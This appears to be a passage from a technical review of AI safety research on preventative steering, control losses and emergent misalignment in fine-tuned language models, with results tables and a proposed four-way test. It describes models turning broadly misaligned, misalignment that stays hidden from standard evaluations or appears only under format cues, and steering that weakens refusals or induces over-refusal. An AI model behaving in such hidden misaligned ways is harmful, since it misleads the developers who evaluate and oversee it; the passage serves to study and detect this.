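The same ability can defeat an intervention. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) blocks selected internal features during fine-tuning to prevent emergent misalignment, but the misalignment returns with enough training, even when the layers after the blocked one are frozen. Further tests suggested that the blocked features were only part of what carries the misalignment. Later training can have a similar effect on a finished model. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) built steering into the weights of five models and found that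 ordinary fine-tuning could largely undo its effect on behaviour while leaving the edit itself almost intact.

Riché and colleagues come closest to full joint training, because they train part of the intervention along with the weights. They first train a LoRA update on the unwanted trait alone and freeze it. They then keep it attached to the model while they train a second LoRA update on the task, and remove it afterwards. In the gated version, a sigmoid gate controls how strongly the frozen update applies at each token, and the gate trains alongside the second update. Both are trained on the ordinary task loss, with no source loss or control loss. The gate starts half open and has a learning rate 30 times higher, so that it adapts before the weights do.

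On average over the nine experiments, the ungated version suppressed the unwanted trait more, while the gated version kept more of the desired one, though the uncertainty was again large. In the three experiments that tested whether unrelated prompts could bring the unwanted trait back, the gated version created a few weak new cases and the ungated version created none. The gated version probably suppressed the trait less because the frozen update stops supplying it wherever the gate closes, so the weights that remain after training have to learn it.

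## Changes in behaviour beyond the target, and how to test for them

The first experiments on preventative steering measured the unwanted trait and MMLU scores, but not whether the trained models still refused harmful requests. In November 2026, Tang and colleagues reported large changes in refusals at steering strengths that hardly affected MMLU.

### Refusals after preventative steering

Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the weights of three models on data that cause either sycophancy or hallucination. During training they added the vector for that trait at one layer, at 13 strengths from 0 to 3, where strength 0 is ordinary fine-tuning. They measured safety with the harmful requests in HarmBench, StrongREJECT and the unsafe part of XSTest. A higher score means the model complied more.

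| Trait | Model | HarmBench attacks succeeding, strength 0 (%) | Strength 3 (%) | Trait score at strength 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2 | 11.9 | 27.9 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 14 | 59.8 |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 48 | 76.4 |

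At strength 0, the trait scores were between 89 and 100 percent. Steering against hallucination cut HarmBench attack success by 39 to 85 points, but hallucination fell much less. Most of the change in safety happened by strength 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96 percent. Tang and colleagues conclude that the vector acts more strongly on refusals than on hallucination. This comparison is rough, because a trait score so close to its maximum may not reflect moderate changes.

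The improvement also varied between benchmarks. On both Qwen models, HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores fell close to zero, while compliance with the unsafe XSTest prompts levelled off at 25 to 30 percent on the smaller model and 37 to 43 percent on the larger one. On Llama, HarmBench attack success fell to a low of 14.5 percent at strength 2.25 and rose again at higher strengths.

None of these benchmarks would penalise a model for refusing everything. XSTest also has harmless prompts that sound dangerous, but the audit reports results only for the unsafe ones. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a general reluctance to answer.

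The benchmarks gave conflicting evidence on whether steering sycophancy made the models safer. On Qwen2.5-7B, the StrongREJECT score fell from 17 to 5 percent while XSTest compliance rose slightly. On Qwen2.5-14B, StrongREJECT fell from 67 to 61 percent while XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59. On Llama, HarmBench attack success rose, and XSTest compliance fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 percent.

Tang and colleagues cite the rise in HarmBench attack success on Llama, from 8.2 to 11.9 percent, as evidence that preventative steering can reduce safety. But the exact HarmBench percentages they report all fit a set of 159 prompts. If they used 159 prompts, successful attacks rose from 13 to 19, which could easily be chance. The 17-point rise in XSTest compliance on Qwen2.5-14B is better evidence.

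MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of strengths, and coherence stayed level or rose slightly, so neither measure showed any sign of a problem. The audit has only one training run for each strength and no confidence intervals. The layers for the 14B model were scaled up from those chosen for the 7B model, and another layer might have given different results.

### Separating the data from the steering

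Without steering (strength 0), HarmBench attack success was 43 to 53 points higher after fine-tuning on hallucination data than after fine-tuning on sycophancy data. This may be because a model trained on hallucination data learns to invent an answer when it should decline, and that habit carries over to harmful requests.

Much of the hallucination vector's apparent benefit may therefore come from preventing damage by the data. On Llama, steering at strength 3 still left attack success well above the 8.2 percent that followed training on sycophancy data. On the Qwen models, attack success ended far below the corresponding figures. The audit did not run the safety benchmarks on the original models, so it cannot show whether steering restored their normal rate of refusal or raised it further.

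"Persona Vectors", which introduced preventative steering, also tested it on data that do not cause unwanted traits. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on correct medical answers and, separately, on medical answers it had written itself. Without steering, neither set made the model more evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucinate. With steering, the evil score stayed at almost zero, while sycophancy and hallucination fell from their normal levels to about zero. MMLU scores barely changed.

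Training on the model's own answers leaves almost nothing to correct, so the vector must have caused most of this change. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the value that fits the data would now be 0, so a vector of strength ε makes the weights learn −ε. Less sycophancy and hallucination may be welcome, but a model could also get a low hallucination score by declining questions it can answer. MMLU would not detect this well because its questions are multiple choice.

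Steering can also interfere with learning a harmless task. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent with ordinary training. When they added an "evil" vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66 percent at strength 1 and fell to 38 percent at strength 5.

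The same kind of vector did no clear harm in supervised training, where the model learns from answers someone else has written. Accuracy on questions in Faroese was 49 percent with the vector and 42 percent without it. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so a vector that spoils those attempts may leave it with little to learn from.

### Side effects with frozen weights

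Some side effects occur without any weight training. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, researchers added fixed vectors to frozen models and found that vectors with no obvious connection to safety made the models refuse fewer harmful requests. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for vectors computed only from harmless examples, including one that made models write in the JSON data format. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that even vectors in random directions can weaken refusals.

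Some steering vectors weaken a model's refusals, and others strengthen them. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested vectors for a range of traits on six models. On all but the smallest model, a vector's effect on refusals closely followed its overlap with the model's refusal direction, which predicted the effect much better than the meaning of the trait did.

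Steering can also make answers less relevant and less coherent. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered a frozen Llama-3.1-8B towards 50 behaviours, from personality traits to impressions of famous people. Steered answers averaged 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting. Those averages cover all their trials, so a carefully chosen steering strength would probably do less damage.

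A loss aimed at a particular side effect can reduce it. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, start with a difference-of-means vector v and learn a direction r of length 1 to remove from it:

v* = v − (r · v) r

If v is (3, −1) and r is (0, 1), the corrected vector is (3, 0). Gradient descent changes only r, while the model's weights stay frozen. The main loss penalises any fall in the probability of typical refusal words on harmful prompts, compared with the unsteered model. Two constraints require the corrected vector to give nearly the same outputs as v on prompts meant to show the target behaviour, and not to make refusals more likely on harmless prompts.

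Each constraint has a weight λ that adjusts itself during training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (constraint loss − allowed loss))

The weight grows while the model violates the constraint and shrinks once the model satisfies it, and η sets how fast the weight changes. In DSAS, the researcher instead picks a fixed weight γ for the control loss. With the adaptive weight, the researcher must still choose how much loss to allow, but that number is easier to interpret than γ.

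Li and Kasneci tested vectors for three behaviours against seven kinds of attack, three of which did not appear in training. The table gives average attack success in percent.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

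The learned direction worked much better than the standard refusal direction, which suggests that the overlap found by Li and colleagues accounts for only part of the damage. On Qwen2.5-7B, attack success ended well below the unsteered level. The loss keeps falling when refusals become more likely than in the original model, so the method can strengthen refusals as well as restore them.

### Can a control loss keep learning narrow?

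Emergent misalignment is a harder test for a control loss, because the unwanted change can appear on almost any subject. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally. They trained a constant steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA update and a rank-32 LoRA update, each in its own run, at layer 24 of a 48-layer chat model whose original weights stayed frozen.

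After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice with no control loss, the model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones. When good advice on other subjects was mixed in, the model was still broadly misaligned even with bad medical advice making up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment fell to zero only with 12 good examples for each bad one, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

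Turner and colleagues then added a KL penalty to keep the trained model's predictions on other subjects close to the original model's. To get examples for the penalty, they had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its good and bad answers, as a similar example in a field such as finance. The penalty covered the bad answers as well as the good ones, so it discouraged training from making bad financial advice more likely. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions.

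A control loss can therefore prevent spread without stopping the intended learning, at least on the questions in this test. The loss even worked for the constant vector, so the later layers must respond to the same shift differently when the subject is medical.

The narrow solution was not stable. When the team removed the penalty and continued training on the medical data, the vector and the LoRA updates all returned to broad misalignment. The broad solution also fitted the medical data better, with a smaller vector or update. To test how well each solution tolerated disturbance, they replaced the learned parameters x with

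x′ = √(1 − ε²) · x + ε · y

where y is random noise at right angles to x. For the same ε, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.

A general habit of giving bad answers fits the medical data better than a specifically medical one. The discussion of the post suggests that this may be because a narrow model must first recognise medical questions. For example, if the broad model always gives the next word of the bad answer a probability of 0.9, its loss is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11. If the narrow model does the same on 95 percent of questions but fails to recognise the other 5 percent as medical, and gives the word a probability of 0.01 on those, its average loss is 0.95 × 0.11 + 0.05 × 4.61 ≈ 0.33, three times as high. The team had not yet tested this explanation.

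In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule, without a penalty on other subjects. No successful run had clearly better general behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. A developer who relies on a control loss should therefore keep using it during later fine-tuning on similar data, or repeat the tests afterwards.

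A weak penalty can also hide broad misalignment. Some of the models that Turner and colleagues trained at low penalty weights gave misaligned answers only when the team scaled up the learned parameters. The penalty had kept the broad change just below the level at which it affected answers. At higher penalty weights, scaling up the parameters no longer produced broad misalignment.

### The choice of control data

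Kaczér and colleagues applied a KL penalty to the harmful training examples instead of to a separate control set. They trained LoRA updates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four kinds of subtly harmful data. Each cell gives the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, then the percentage for questions like those in the training data.

| Method | Code | Legal | Medical | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
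| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0 / 51.6 | 25.3 / 22.7 | 19.8 / 51.7 | 26.3 / 16.8 |
| KL penalty | 0.4 / 25.7 | 2.2 / 8.7 | 1.6 / 35.8 | 2.0 / 6.6 |
| Distance between activations | 3.6 / 53.0 | 26.8 / 22.0 | 20.2 / 51.3 | 24.4 / 17.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.1 / 51.3 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.8 / 6.2 |
| Selected harmless examples added | 0.3 / 52.8 | 0.8 / 21.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The KL penalty cut general misalignment by about 90 percent, but it also reduced what the model learned from the data, as one would expect from a penalty on the examples that training is supposed to change. In another test, the model had to learn arithmetic in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30 to 38 percent accuracy, while training with the penalty reached only 0 to 1 percent. The penalty did not lower accuracy on the Faroese questions, where the model scored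 45 percent with it and 42 percent with ordinary fine-tuning.

The loss in the third row uses the squared distance between the activations of the trained and original models, much like the control loss in DSAS. It had almost no effect on either kind of question, so its weight was probably too low for a fair test.

The best overall method added harmless data equal to 5 percent of the original amount. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples on which several deliberately misaligned models had much higher loss than an aligned model, then removed refusals, which had made the trained model less coherent. Randomly chosen examples also helped, but less than the selected ones. For instance, the random examples reduced general misalignment after medical training to 4.4 percent. The same selection method could in principle supply inputs for a control loss, although Kaczér and colleagues did not try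 this.

These results look better for mixed data than those of Turner and colleagues, who needed far more good examples. But the models, data and tests differed, and each score in the table comes from a single run. Details as small as answer length can also affect the results. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misalignment almost at once, largely because their answers differed in length from the harmful ones. After the researchers evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again.

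Training on mixed data can also leave misalignment that standard questions do not reveal. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20 percent insecure code and 80 percent harmless conversation. On standard questions, at most 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned. When the system prompt asked for answers in a code template, 22.3 percent were misaligned, although the questions had nothing to do with programming.

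Training on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations had a similar result, as did inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues did not test a KL penalty or preventative steering, so it is unknown whether the narrow models of Turner and colleagues would stay at zero if, for example, a question about history were written in the style of a medical consultation.

### Predicting how far a behaviour spreads

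A method can also appear to limit spread simply because the model has learned less. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, offer a way to tell the difference. They fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain and measured the same behaviour in others. Across models and training settings, the two rates roughly followed

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

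Φ⁻¹ turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1. If α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe answers to 84 percent of medical questions should do so on about 54 percent of questions in the new domain. For a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 percent of medical questions, the prediction is 31 percent.

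Each pair of domains has its own line. For models left out of the fitting, the lines explained a median of 94 percent of the variation for sycophancy but only 67 percent for unsafe advice. A developer could use such a line to decide which domains to test first, but would still need to run the tests.

Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) altered the slope β by at most 0.13 on the model examined most closely. These changes reduced spread mainly because the model learned less. Training only the last three layers had a larger effect for unsafe advice, lowering the slope by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. Once the model had learned to give unsafe advice well, the behaviour also spread less for a given rate in the training domain. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference, and the behaviour spread almost completely.

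When Mukherjee and colleagues added steering vectors to a frozen model instead, the slope did not consistently rise or fall from early to late layers. Placing a steering module late in the network may therefore not limit spread the way training only late layers can.

The formula also helps interpret the KL results above. In the medical experiment, the penalty reduced misaligned answers in the training domain from 51.7 to 35.8 percent. If the penalty only made the model learn less, a fairly steep slope of 1 would predict a fall in general misalignment from 19.8 to about 10 percent. It fell to 1.6 percent, so the penalty seems to have reduced the spread itself. This is only a rough check, because nobody has fitted a line for these questions.

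### A four-way test for a jointly trained system

Testing only the finished system can miss changes in its weights, because the module may cancel their effects, as in the example on joint training. Testing both the old and new weights, each with the module off and on, is more informative.

Each version answers the same three groups of prompts: source inputs, control inputs not used in training, and unseen inputs for situations the control set doesn't cover.

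Suppose a system should raise the politeness of a model's replies to rude messages from 20 to 80 on a scale of 100, and leave all other replies at 60. These invented scores show how it could appear to succeed:

| Weights | Module | Source inputs | Control inputs | Unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Old | On | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| New | Off | 40 | 80 | 80 |
| New | On | 80 | 60 | 75 |

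On source and control inputs, the finished system (last row) scores exactly what the developer wanted. The new weights alone add 20 points everywhere (third row). On control inputs, the module subtracts those 20 points, which hides the change. On unseen inputs, it subtracts only 5, so the finished system is 15 points too polite there.

The four scores also show whether the weights have learned to work with the module. The interaction is the module's effect on the new weights minus its effect on the old ones:

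interaction = (new, on − new, off) − (old, on − old, off)

On source inputs this is (80 − 40) − (60 − 20) = 0. The module has the same effect on both sets of weights, so joint training has only added a general shift. Suppose another system scored 20, 50, 20 and 80 on source inputs, in the order of the table. Its weights would behave normally with the module off, and the interaction would be (80 − 20) − (50 − 20) = 30, as expected if training has prepared the weights for steering. The version with the old weights and the module on serves only as a comparison, since it may give poor answers because the module was not trained with those weights.

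Yu and colleagues tested all four versions in their experiments with a replaced MLP. On Gemma-3-12B with a CAA vector, the interaction for harmful answers was (12.3 − 11.1) − (32.8 − 10.9) = −20.7 points. The reduction in harmful answers therefore appeared only with steering on, while part of the increase in corrigibility appeared even with it off, so a single measure would have missed one of these results.

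When a module is trained on a frozen network, the weights stay the same, so there are only two versions of the model, one with the module and one without it. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing both before deployment, and again whenever the vector, the layers it is applied to, or its strength changes.

The choice of unseen inputs matters most. They should include prompts on other subjects that share the style or format of the training data, since Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only with such cues. They should also include harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them, to detect whether the model refuses more or less often than before. The audit by Tang and colleagues is a reason to use several safety benchmarks, along with tests of knowledge and coherence. Training can also make a gate's readings unreliable.

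It is also worth repeating the test with a larger module strength and a scaled-up weight update. Turner and colleagues found misalignment this way that their ordinary questions had not revealed. Large changes can damage any model, so the developer should look for the unwanted behaviour in answers that are still coherent.

Averages can hide changes. If half the control replies score 20 points higher for politeness and half score 20 points lower, the average doesn't change, so the developer should also compare the replies prompt by prompt. The number of prompts limits what the test can detect. If a behaviour occurs in 10 percent of replies, the rate measured on 200 prompts can easily be 4 points too high or too low. Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty, and the developer has to train the system more than once to estimate them.
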